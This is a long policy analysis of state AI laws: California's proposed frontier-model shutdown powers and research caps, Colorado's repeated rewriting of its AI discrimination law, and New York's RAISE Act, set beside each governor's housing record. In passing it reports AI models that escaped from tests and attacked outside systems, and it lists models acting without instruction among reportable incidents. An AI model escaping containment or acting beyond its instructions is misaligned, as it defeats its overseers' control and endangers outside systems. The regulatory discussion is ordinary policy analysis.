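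"We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," the report says, in a passage quoted in *Newsom*, on the grassroots campaign website AI Special Session. The reason is probably that an immediate cap would have to rest on a number chosen without the information the rest of the design would provide. The disclosures would show officials how much research companies had handed over to AI, and the trigger would require a finding about risk before the state interfered. Legislators would also have to define automated research, including whether it covers an engineer asking a model to write part of a program.

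The campaign wants a cap now because, it argues, the technology moves faster than government and "by the time the danger is clear it ...". This is a serious objection to a standby power. Before a cap could bind anyone, the legislature would have to pass a law, companies would have to file their disclosures, and officials would have to agree on what the disclosures meant, possibly while a company's lawyers disputed the finding. If self-improvement happened quickly, it could be over before the state had finished gathering evidence. But the campaign's argument supports a fast process more strongly than it supports any particular level for the cap. A law could partly address the concern by requiring disclosures immediately and giving officials a short deadline to decide.

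Newsom's critics on the other side think he had already gone too far before the summer. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argued in *California's AI contradiction* that an executive order he signed in March 2026 abandoned the reasoning of his own veto message. In that 2024 message, he had asked for regulation grounded in "empirical evidence and science". R Street said the order applied strict standards without that foundation.

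The same complaint has less force against most of the November report, because models had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Those incidents are good evidence for requiring faster reporting and for making companies prove they can contain and stop their models. They are much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, since a model can break into a company without being able to design its successor. A skeptic could accept the reporting and shutdown proposals and still ask for more evidence before giving the state power over how companies do research.

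State-set standards with a shutdown power would also raise the question of whether states or the federal government should regulate AI more sharply than SB 53's disclosure rules do. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Even Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, a strong supporter of the report, expected debates about state and federal power and disagreements over "logistics, timing, and costs".

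Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's first expert group, said the company was encouraged that the report had moved the conversation forward on matters such as independent evaluation. His statement did not commit Anthropic to the whole plan.

### A special session or a new governor

Newsom raised the possibility of a special session in an interview with Politico published on September 17, the day before he signed his order. The agencies' recommendations could have given legislators a starting point. After the report came out, AI Special Session asked him to call a session before he leaves office in January. AVERI recommended that he either call a session or use his existing powers, arguing that frontier AI is advancing regardless of the legislative calendar.

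The calendar gives some support to their demand. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, but under California's constitution, neither house can act on an ordinary bill until the 31st day after its introduction unless three quarters of its members waive the rule. Newsom's term ends on January 4, so without a special session he is very unlikely to sign any of his own recommendations into law. An ordinary bill passed in the spring of 2027 would normally take effect at the start of 2028, unless two thirds of each house vote to make it urgent. A law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends.

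There is still a reasonable case for waiting. The report leaves basic questions about the auditors open, and Bullock pointed out that the value of its incident rules would depend heavily on the wording of the law. California's hasty 2025 exemption of factories from environmental review had recently led to a long dispute, and a hurried shutdown power could cause a similar one during an emergency.

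Newsom chose a weaker measure than a special session. At a Politico event in San Francisco on December 1, he said he would issue another executive order the following week, "amplifying" newly drafted AI safety bills. According to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), four lawmakers had written bills based on the report, but he did not name them. He said agencies could begin their administrative work early and "hit the ground running" if the bills passed, which he thought might happen within a few months.

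Such an order could save time by letting an agency start hiring technical staff or drafting licensing criteria before the legislature acted, and some of that work would be useful for SB 813 anyway. But the order could not make a company accept an auditor, report a break-in within 48 hours or turn off a model. The year before, Newsom had used the budget to force through his changes to environmental review. By December 2026 the budget was already settled, and he had no comparable leverage.

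The decisions will therefore fall mostly to Becerra. He called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet its strongest, which he said "begins to change in January". He intends to work with the legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He did not include a cap on automated AI research, and said only that he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to".

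## Colorado, 2024 to 2026: Polis signs an AI law, delays it and replaces it

On May 17, 2024, four days after he signed two of his main housing bills, Jared Polis signed a law against discrimination by AI systems and told legislators that he had reservations about it. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in 2026. The replacement still requires companies to tell people about automated decisions but no longer requires them to check in advance whether their systems discriminate. Neither law addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models.

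### Polis's housing laws

In 2023 Polis backed a single large bill to allow more apartments across Colorado. It passed the state House but failed in the Senate after cities fought it. He tried again in 2024 with several smaller bills because, he said in Reason's *Rent Free Q&A* (2024), these could attract "separate, distinct, and overlapping coalitions".

The most ambitious of them, House Bill 1313, covers 31 cities and counties with frequent transit, according to *Here's what Polis' affordable-housing package, now in law, does* in The Sum & Substance, a business news site published by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Each must zone for an average of 40 homes an acre near transit. Under the formula in the Colorado General Assembly's *Housing in Transit-Oriented Communities* (2024), a city with 300 acres near transit must zone for 12,000 homes, though nobody has to build them. Cities have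 until December 31, 2026 to show they have met the goal, and those that do can apply for grants from a $35 million fund. An earlier draft would have let the state withhold highway money from cities that refused. The sponsors dropped that penalty to get the bill through the Senate, which passed it 19 to 15.

House Bill 1152 lets many homeowners add an accessory dwelling unit, a small second home such as a backyard cottage. It applies in metropolitan-area cities of at least 1,000 people and in some large unincorporated suburbs, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Accessory Dwelling Units* (2024). House Bill 1304 stops cities from requiring parking for most apartment buildings near transit. The Senate narrowed it, and Market Urbanism's *Colorado housing reform wins in Round 2* notes that a city can still require up to one space per home in larger or affordable buildings if it publishes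 findings that less parking would cause harm.

Polis told Reason that the biggest barrier to housing in Colorado was getting permission to build it. He said required parking added $10,000 to $30,000 to the cost of a home, and that a homeowner who wanted a backyard unit might face years of delay and tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. He wouldn't abolish zoning. He said a neighbor has a legitimate complaint about a 50-story tower that keeps a house in shade all day, but not about a duplex. At the signing he called the right to build a backyard home a "new freedom", according to Mile High CRE's *Governor Polis Signs Bills to Create More Affordable Housing* (2024). He told Colorado Public Radio (2024) that the state would become more affordable over the next two to five years.

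Opponents in both parties replied that cities knew their own roads and sewers better than the state did. Senator JoAnn Ginal, a Democrat from Fort Collins, called House Bill 1313 legislation "written by and for developers, not Colorado".

Polis's reasoning about neighbors could support AI regulation as easily as oppose it. If the government should step in when one person's choices harm another, it can reasonably regulate software that unlawfully rejects tenants or job applicants. Polis did not mention AI in the Reason interview. He came closer to connecting the two subjects on May 14, 2026, when he signed the new AI law together with a law that makes state agencies review their rules every five years. He said he wanted "the minimum amount of regulation to achieve the best outcome", but he was talking about the agency reviews, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation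 bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). In The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026), a reporter interpreted the pairing as a signal that Polis wanted to cut regulation for business generally.

Polis did reason similarly about who should make the rules for housing and AI. He wanted the state to overrule cities on housing, partly because a transit line around Denver can cross many of them, and he wanted Congress to set one AI standard for all the states.

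### What the 2024 AI law required

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, was the main sponsor of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). As enacted, the law applied to high-risk systems used in decisions about education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company met the law's specific requirements, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

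Developers had to give their customers a summary of the training data, a description of their tests for discrimination, and instructions for using and monitoring the system. They also had to publish a statement about the high-risk systems they sold. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

Deployers had more to do. Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees buys software that scores job applications. Before using it, the company needs a policy for managing the risk of discrimination. The policy must be reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the federal government's AI risk management framework. The company also needs an impact assessment, a document that describes the software's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination, and what the company has done about those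 risks. It must repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the software.

The company must then tell all 1,000 applicants, before it decides, that AI will play a substantial part in the decision. It must give each of the 800 people it rejects a statement of the main reasons, including how the score contributed and where the data came from. Rejected applicants can correct wrong information and appeal, and a person must review the appeal if technically feasible.

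Now suppose that 140 men but only 60 women get interviews, because the software marks down anyone with a long gap between jobs. The company, unlike a rejected woman, can see everyone's results, and the law required it to check for discrimination at least once a year. Whether the difference in interviews was unlawful would depend partly on whether the company could show that unbroken employment mattered for the work. If the company found that the software had discriminated unlawfully, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

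A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the policy and the impact assessment if it met several conditions, such as not training the software on its own data. It still had to send the notices and hear appeals. Banks and insurers could comply by following comparable rules from their own regulators.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Rejected applicants couldn't sue under it, but they kept their rights under older discrimination laws. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a defense if it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

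The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis that people could appeal a decision "simply because it was adverse". The act did let applicants appeal without any sign of discrimination, so all 800 people in the example could have appealed. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reported that Logan Cerkovnik, who runs a Denver AI start-up, worried that his company might be liable if a bank misused a general-purpose tool to judge loan applications. The act partly addressed that concern by limiting a developer's duty of care to the "intended and contracted uses" of its system.

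Others thought the law was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticized its enforcement provisions and its exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets, but told The Colorado Sun it was "as good as I could hope for". Most technology groups disliked the bill, but Workday, which sells hiring software, congratulated Polis on the law while agreeing that it needed improvement.

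### The signing letter and the promise to revise

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Polis to veto the bill, and his own administration had asked Rodriguez to set up a task force instead. Rodriguez had written the bill to match one in Connecticut, but Lamont threatened to veto that one, which left Colorado to go first on its own. The Colorado House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate passed it 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

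Polis explained himself in a letter to legislators, and his first complaint was the burden on business. He wrote that the law created "a complex compliance regime" with only narrow exceptions for small deployers, in a passage quoted in Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*. The complaint was fair, because the hiring company would have had to keep a policy, an assessment and hundreds of individual explanations for a single piece of software, and the vendor's other customers would have had to assess much the same product again.

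He also warned that a "patchwork" of state laws could hold back innovation and competition. If Congress did not act, he wanted Colorado's legislators to amend the law to follow evidence-based recommendations. There was no patchwork in 2024, since Colorado was the first state with such a law, and Rodriguez had tried to prevent one by coordinating with Connecticut. But Polis was right that companies would face extra costs if other states wrote different rules.

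He still held this view in May 2026, when he told business leaders in Denver that it was very difficult when a state of Colorado's size "tries to assert itself in a way that cuts us off from opportunity", according to Colorado Newsline's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations* (2026). That is an argument for national standards, but it doesn't amount to support for a federal moratorium, which would stop states from regulating AI even if Congress didn't replace their laws.

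In his letter, Polis wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", and he asked legislators to reconsider that approach. But American law has covered unintended discrimination for decades. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a hiring test could violate federal law if it screened out Black applicants and had no demonstrated connection to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Colorado's act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so although it gave companies new duties to look for discrimination, it did not obviously make any new kind of result illegal.

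Polis had a better point when he asked about the effect of "a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI systems only". A manager who throws out résumés by hand never has to write an impact assessment, even if he or she is more biased than the software. The usual answer is that one flawed product can reject people at hundreds of companies in the same way. That is a reason to test the product, but not to make every company that buys it repeat the work.

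Polis signed the bill anyway because it would not take effect until February 1, 2026, which he told reporters left "ample time" for improvements. Signing it meant that opponents had to pass a new law before that deadline, whereas a veto would have made supporters start again. Each time negotiations failed, Rodriguez's version stayed on the books.

Business groups quickly cited the reservations in Polis's signing statement. AFSA (2024), which represents consumer lenders, did so in a joint industry letter that asked him to work with legislators on its concerns. On June 13, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, published a joint letter promising to revise the law before it took effect. They planned to narrow the definition of AI, put more of the burden on developers and less on small businesses that used their products, and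 replace advance disclosures with investigations after the fact. People would take complaints about discrimination to the attorney general instead of appealing to the company. They also said they were open to delaying the law.

They could not agree on the details. The Colorado Sun reported that Rodriguez tried and failed to rewrite the law in the 2025 regular session, and that a last-minute attempt to postpone it also failed. The next regular session would open on January 14, 2026, 18 days before companies had to comply.

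### The special session of August 2025

President Trump's tax law gave Polis another chance to change the AI law. The tax law cut Colorado's revenue and left a state budget gap of about $750 million, so Polis called legislators back to Denver in August. A month earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) had pointed out that a session on the budget would also let him reopen the AI law. Polis put the law on the agenda, and Rodriguez said repeatedly that he wasn't happy about that.

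The budget was a real reason to hold the session but a poor reason to rewrite the AI law. According to the Colorado Governor's Office (2025), the state repaired the budget with nearly $250 million from closing corporate tax loopholes, $325 million from reserves, and roughly $250 million in spending cuts and transfers. None of this came from the AI law. Groups representing school boards and school executives did say that schools could not afford to comply by February, but that would have been a future expense, not part of the shortfall that Trump's law had created.

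The private costs were harder to judge because the law had not taken effect, so nobody could observe what compliance cost. Technology companies and venture capitalists argued that the law would raise costs and hinder innovation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Law Tests Gov. Jared Polis as Special Session Begins* (2025). Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber said that businesses were pausing expansions or thinking about leaving the state, as The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported. Some of them may have meant it, but companies also had an incentive to talk about leaving while legislators were deciding.

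Legislators considered rival plans. Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone proposed Senate Bill 4, which would have replaced much of the 2024 law with simpler disclosures. Companies would still have had to explain why an algorithm had denied someone a job interview or insurance coverage. House Bill 1008 would have delayed the rules until October 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-008* (2025) would have repealed the 2024 law and relied on existing laws against discrimination.

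By Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez seemed to have a deal with consumer advocates and the technology industry on Senate Bill 4. It collapsed overnight over a late amendment that would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full damages from either company. If a court awarded a rejected job applicant $100,000 and found the software vendor 60% at fault, the applicant could still demand the whole sum from the employer, which would then have to recover $60,000 from the vendor. This rule helps victims when one company is bankrupt or hard to sue, but a company with a small share of the blame may have to pay all the damages.

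The amendment also removed language that would have protected some companies from liability. Technology leaders said that no other state had such a rule for AI and that developers would leave Colorado. Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said it would have meant "higher legal risks for all businesses". On Monday Rodriguez concluded that the bill would probably lose in the Senate. He replaced its contents with a provision delaying the 2024 law from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

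Titone took her name off the bill and urged colleagues to vote against it. She said of the technology companies, "They don't want to be responsible." The House passed the delay 48 to 14, and 12 of the 14 votes against it came from Democrats who wanted to keep the February date. No more than three senators opposed it. Polis signed it on August 28 as SB25B-004.

This is the clearest case of industry pressure in Colorado's record. Legislators had an agreement, but it collapsed within a day after business groups objected to one provision. The companies still did not get everything they might have wanted, because the 2024 law stayed in place and its deadline was postponed by only five months, less than House Bill 1008 would have allowed.

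### A lawsuit and a deal

In late 2025 Polis convened a task force that included technology companies, business groups, labor unions and progressive organizations. Its members negotiated well into the 2026 session. Once they agreed, they asked legislators not to change the main terms, Klamann reports in *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination*.

While they were talking, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, and by exempting some uses of AI meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge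 to Colorado AI law* (2026) pointed out that Colorado's was the only state AI law Trump had named in his 2025 executive order on AI.

The first argument resembles Polis's complaint about intent, although he objected on policy grounds and the department made a constitutional claim. The second argument overstated the exemption, which the department described as a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms". The exemption covered only systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants. An employer could have used AI to advertise a job to more women, but the exemption's text included nothing about choosing whom to hire.

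Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred penalties for violations until two weeks after the court ruled on xAI's upcoming request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Rodriguez introduced the task force's bill, SB 26-189, four days later. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The lawsuit can't have started this process, because the task force had already been at work for months. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) noted that the new law left out the diversity provision the Justice Department had attacked. The omission is weak evidence of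 federal influence, because the provision was an exception to the definition of algorithmic discrimination, a term the new law doesn't use.

Klamann thought the rewrite appeared to make the suit moot, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the pending case might delay the new law.

### What the 2026 law keeps and drops

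The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions about people. It covers the same subjects as the 2024 law, except legal services.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk policy and yearly impact assessment | Most deployers | Dropped |
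| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice before a decision | Sent directly to each person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, role of the AI, and type and source of data | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days, with details of the data on request |
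| Review by a person | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Small deployers | Exempt from the policy and assessment on certain conditions | No general exemption |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that found and fixed it themselves | 60 days after a warning, where a fix is possible, until 2030 |
| Contracts that shift liability for discrimination | Not covered | Void if they protect a company from its own acts |
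| Start | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The hiring company would have much less work to do. It could post a notice on its careers page instead of writing to 1,000 applicants. It would still have to give each of the 800 people it rejected a plain description of the software's role, and they could still ask for a person to reconsider. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the score. But the company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law leaves the attorney general to clarify the requirement. A company facing 800 requests would probably argue that reviewing all of them was not reasonable.

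The larger change is that the 2026 law doesn't require anyone to compare the men's results with the women's. If the software marks down people with gaps between jobs, each rejected woman may get an accurate notice and still not know that the software rejected women more often. The 2024 law required the companies that had the data to check for this. Under the 2026 law, such discrimination may come to light only if someone sues or the attorney general investigates. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, which could help such a case.

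The new law is tougher on contracts. Software vendors often ask customers to cover the cost of lawsuits. SB 26-189 voids those clauses where they would protect a vendor or a customer from liability for its own discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately. Courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to their share of the fault, and the law adds no new joint and several liability. This is milder than the liability that companies rejected in August 2025, and they accepted it nine months later. In the $100,000 case, the vendor would normally owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000. The vendor would owe nothing under this provision if the employer had used the software in a way the vendor never intended or advertised.

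Several changes remove duplicate requirements with little loss to consumers. A lender that explains a loan denial under federal law doesn't need to send a second notice if the first one covers Colorado's requirements. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records. Hospitals are exempt from most of the law, except when they use AI in hiring or to decide who qualifies for financial help.

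Most of SB 26-189, including the part that replaces the 2024 law, takes effect only on January 1, 2027. On a plain reading, the 2024 law therefore came into force on June 30, 2026, and will remain in force until the end of December. It has had no practical effect, because only Weiser can enforce it and, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, he said he would not do so that summer.

### An industry victory or a repair

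Rodriguez called the new law one "that nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with", and he admitted to CBS News that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time" in 2024. His change of mind is good evidence that parts of the old law needed fixing. He had spent two years trying to simplify its appeals and disclosures and had little reason to weaken his own achievement if he thought it worked well. Labor and progressive groups also took part in negotiating the replacement, and nearly every legislator voted for it.

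The 2026 law gave Polis less than he had asked for in the joint letter of June 2024, which recorded what he was ready to change before the long lobbying campaign. The letter proposed sending consumers' appeals to the attorney general, but the law still lets people ask the company for a human review. The letter also proposed moving the burden from small businesses to developers, but businesses that use the software still have most of the duties. The definition of the technology stayed broad. It now covers any computation on personal data that helps someone make a decision about a person, with exceptions for things like calculators and simple spreadsheets. The law is narrower mainly because the software must actually affect the outcome, while the old one required only that it could. If industry had simply dictated the terms, it would probably have done better on these points.

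The companies still won on prevention, because the replacement law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Calling this a repair assumes that no simpler version would have worked. Legislators could have asked each developer to test its product once and share the results with every customer, which would have met Polis's complaint about complexity. They could also have raised the 50-employee limit. Nobody can say the original duties failed in practice, because no company ever faced a penalty for ignoring them.

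The state has also set aside little money to enforce the remaining requirements. SB 26-189 gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for its first budget year, on the assumption that the work will need four tenths of one employee. The attorney general must write rules on explanations and human review by January 1, the day companies' duties begin.

Impact assessments were the part of Colorado's law closest to a CEQA review, since they required businesses to study possible harm before and while they acted. Polis preferred to let companies act and have the attorney general investigate afterwards, which fits his approach to housing. But he also had other reasons for this preference, since he had founded internet companies before he entered politics and Colorado's technology industry had been asking him for relief since the day he signed the first law.

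Polis sided with the technology industry again after the AI law was settled. He vetoed limits on using AI and other data to set consumers' prices and workers' wages, according to Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026). He also rejected restrictions on self-driving commercial trucks, saying they would have kept Colorado from "being on the cutting edge of innovation". Axios counted at least five vetoes that year in which he sided with the industry. No task force had reached a deal on those bills, and he did not sign them and ask for changes later, as he had with the AI law.

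## New York, 2025 to 2026: Hochul rewrites the RAISE Act

Kathy Hochul got her changes to New York's AI bill before she signed it, while Polis signed Colorado's AI law and then spent two years trying to change it. In December 2025 she offered New York's legislators a near copy of California's SB 53 to replace the RAISE Act, the stricter frontier AI bill they had passed in June. The legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and gained a new state office to run the law, but they lost the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. Five months after signing, Hochul exempted most new housing from the state's environmental reviews.

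### Hochul's building record

Hochul's first big housing plan failed. In January 2023 she proposed to build 800,000 homes in ten years by giving every community a target. Those in and around New York City would have had to add 3% to their housing every three years, and those upstate 1%. If a community missed its target and then turned down a project with enough affordable homes, the developer could have asked the state to overrule it. Suburban politicians in both parties objected to losing control of zoning, and legislative leaders, who preferred to offer towns money, left the plan out of that spring's budget.

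Hochul asked much less of the suburbs in her 2026 proposal, "Let Them Build". She proposed exempting most new housing from the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), New York's counterpart to CEQA. She considered the review process overly bureaucratic and thought it often duplicated local laws, according to New York Focus' *New York State Budget Set to Remove Major Barrier to New Housing* (2026).

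National Law Review reported that the state Senate advanced a narrower version and the Assembly offered no counterproposal, but the final text stayed close to Hochul's. It also included some of the Senate's wording. In *Senator Rachel May Secures Environmental Review Reforms in State Budget* (New York State Senate), May said that part of it came from her own bill and complained that the old reviews had favored sprawl over infill. Hochul signed the budget on May 27, and the housing exemption did not have to wait for agency rules, according to the law firm Cuddy & Feder (2026). Hochul said that "red tape and duplicative reviews" had stopped New York from building, according to *Hochul signs FY27 budget measure including 'Let Them Build' agenda* (New York Construction Report).

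The exemption does not cover homes on undeveloped or agricultural land, and it is sharply limited in rural areas. Shops and offices can take up at most 50,000 square feet of a project in New York City and 20% of the floor area elsewhere, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New York State Budget Law Narrows SEQRA* (2026). Developers still need the usual permits and must follow rules on wetlands, historic buildings and local land use (Nixon Peabody, 2026).

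"When communities say yes to housing, we should let them build," Hochul said when she announced the budget deal. In 2023 she had wanted the state to overrule communities that refused new housing. The 2026 law speeds up projects that a town is willing to approve, but it still lets a suburb allow only detached houses.

Hochul has also tried to bring AI research to the state. In 2024 she launched Empire AI, a public-private partnership that is building a computing center in Buffalo for university researchers. She has since launched an AI research center at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

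She has been warier of commercial data centers. On July 14, 2026, she ordered a one-year pause on new ones that would use more than 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes, unless they already had their permits. The Real Deal's *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (2026) reported that the state would use the time to assess the centers' environmental effects, set consistent standards, and write rules on how data centers can supply their own energy. Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that legislators had already passed a bill with a one-year moratorium, but Hochul acted on her own. The next day, Hughes and Chayes (2026) reported in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* that business groups had warned the pause could hurt the state.

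Within two months, Hochul had removed environmental reviews for apartments and paused new data centers so that the state could review their environmental effects. ABC7 New York's *Gov. Hochul signs executive order pausing new AI data centers* (2026) quotes her explanation, which began with the threat that data centers would "hike up utility bills". She seems to care more about the cost of living than about building in general. New apartments add to the supply of housing, which New Yorkers find too expensive, while a large data center competes with residents for electricity.

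### The bill that passed in June 2025

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat with a master's degree in machine learning, wrote the RAISE Act with state Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said AI companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He wanted a minimum standard that companies would have to meet even when racing to hit a quarterly profit target. He sent the leading companies a draft in the fall of 2024 and another that December. Some replied in detail, while others, he said, kept quiet and later paid for the campaign against the bill.

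Both houses passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. Much like SB 1047, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. The main duties fell on any company that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models, regardless of its revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, which has little or no revenue but is thought to carry out large training runs.

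The bill also tried to cover knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its training cost more than $5 million. According to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the provision was meant to catch companies such as China's DeepSeek. But a developer had no duties under the bill until its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million, so a company that distilled models for $6 million each would have had to make 17 of them first.

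Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, resulting from one of the kinds of weapon covered by SB 1047 or from a model committing a crime without meaningful human involvement. The developer also had to explain its testing in detail, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and publish the protocol with redactions. The attorney general could demand a nearly complete copy.

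The bill's strictest rule prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included the company's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate it, so the ban could apply even to a model that was never released.

Developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. Theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the company's controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for counted even if nobody was hurt, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

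The bill that the two houses passed did not require audits or protect whistleblowers, although Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both among the provisions that Hochul's amendments removed. The law firm was probably working from an earlier draft.

### Six months of lobbying

New York's legislators normally hold a bill they have passed until the governor requests it, as MultiState explained. The governor can wait until the end of the year if the bill is controversial. In June 2023, for example, legislators passed a ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival. Hochul asked for the bill on December 22 and vetoed it.

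The wait gave opponents of the RAISE Act plenty of time to lobby. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, called for a veto, and Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". Transformer traced at least $300,000 in spending against AI regulation in New York to the American Innovators Network, a campaign group backed by a16z. The group committed more than $250,000 to contracts with lobbying firms, one of which promised "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. Its Google advertisements about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times. Gounardes said he hadn't seen lobbying so intense since his bill to protect children on social media.

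The bill's supporters included labor groups, some start-ups and investors, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had also backed SB 1047. Transformer cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported it but did not give the question's wording, and wording had greatly changed the results of polls on SB 1047.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 in September gave the industry an alternative to seeking a veto. Insiders now thought a veto unlikely and worried more that Hochul would weaken the bill. By December, AI companies and start-ups were urging her to bring it closer to California's law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. This request was easier to grant than a veto because Hochul could satisfy much of the opposition and still say that she had signed an AI safety law.

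### Hochul's draft and the bargain

On December 9, Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the entire bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), based on a copy of the draft, reported that she had removed key provisions the technology industry opposed.

The accounts disagree about whether the draft required companies to report incidents. A person familiar with the negotiations told Axios that it dropped the requirement, but Dayen reported in The American Prospect that it gave companies 15 days to report. Dayen's version is more convincing because SB 53 has the same deadline. The Axios source may have meant incidents in which nobody is hurt, since the draft excluded most of those.

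Dayen saw the draft as a win for technology interests that had been raising money for Hochul. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, had both recently held fundraisers for her. But Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations had "no impact on government decisions". Since both sides had raised money for her, the fundraisers alone cannot explain why she favored one side. She also seems to have gone further than some of her donors wanted. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, although it wanted the two laws to be more alike.

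Legislators initially refused. One person who had seen the draft told Lapowsky that Hochul's message was "Take it or leave it." Another saw little difference between signing her version and vetoing the bill, since the companies already had to follow the same rules in California. But neither side had a good alternative to a deal. If Hochul vetoed the bill, she would have no AI safety law to show while she criticized Washington for not passing one, and the sponsors would have to start again in January.

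Hochul and the bill's sponsors settled within ten days. The sponsors accepted California's text as the base, and Hochul agreed to the 72-hour deadline, stricter requirements for describing the safety plan, higher fines for repeat violations, and a new office with the power to write rules. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) listed the revenue test and the missing ban on unsafe releases among the sponsors' main losses.

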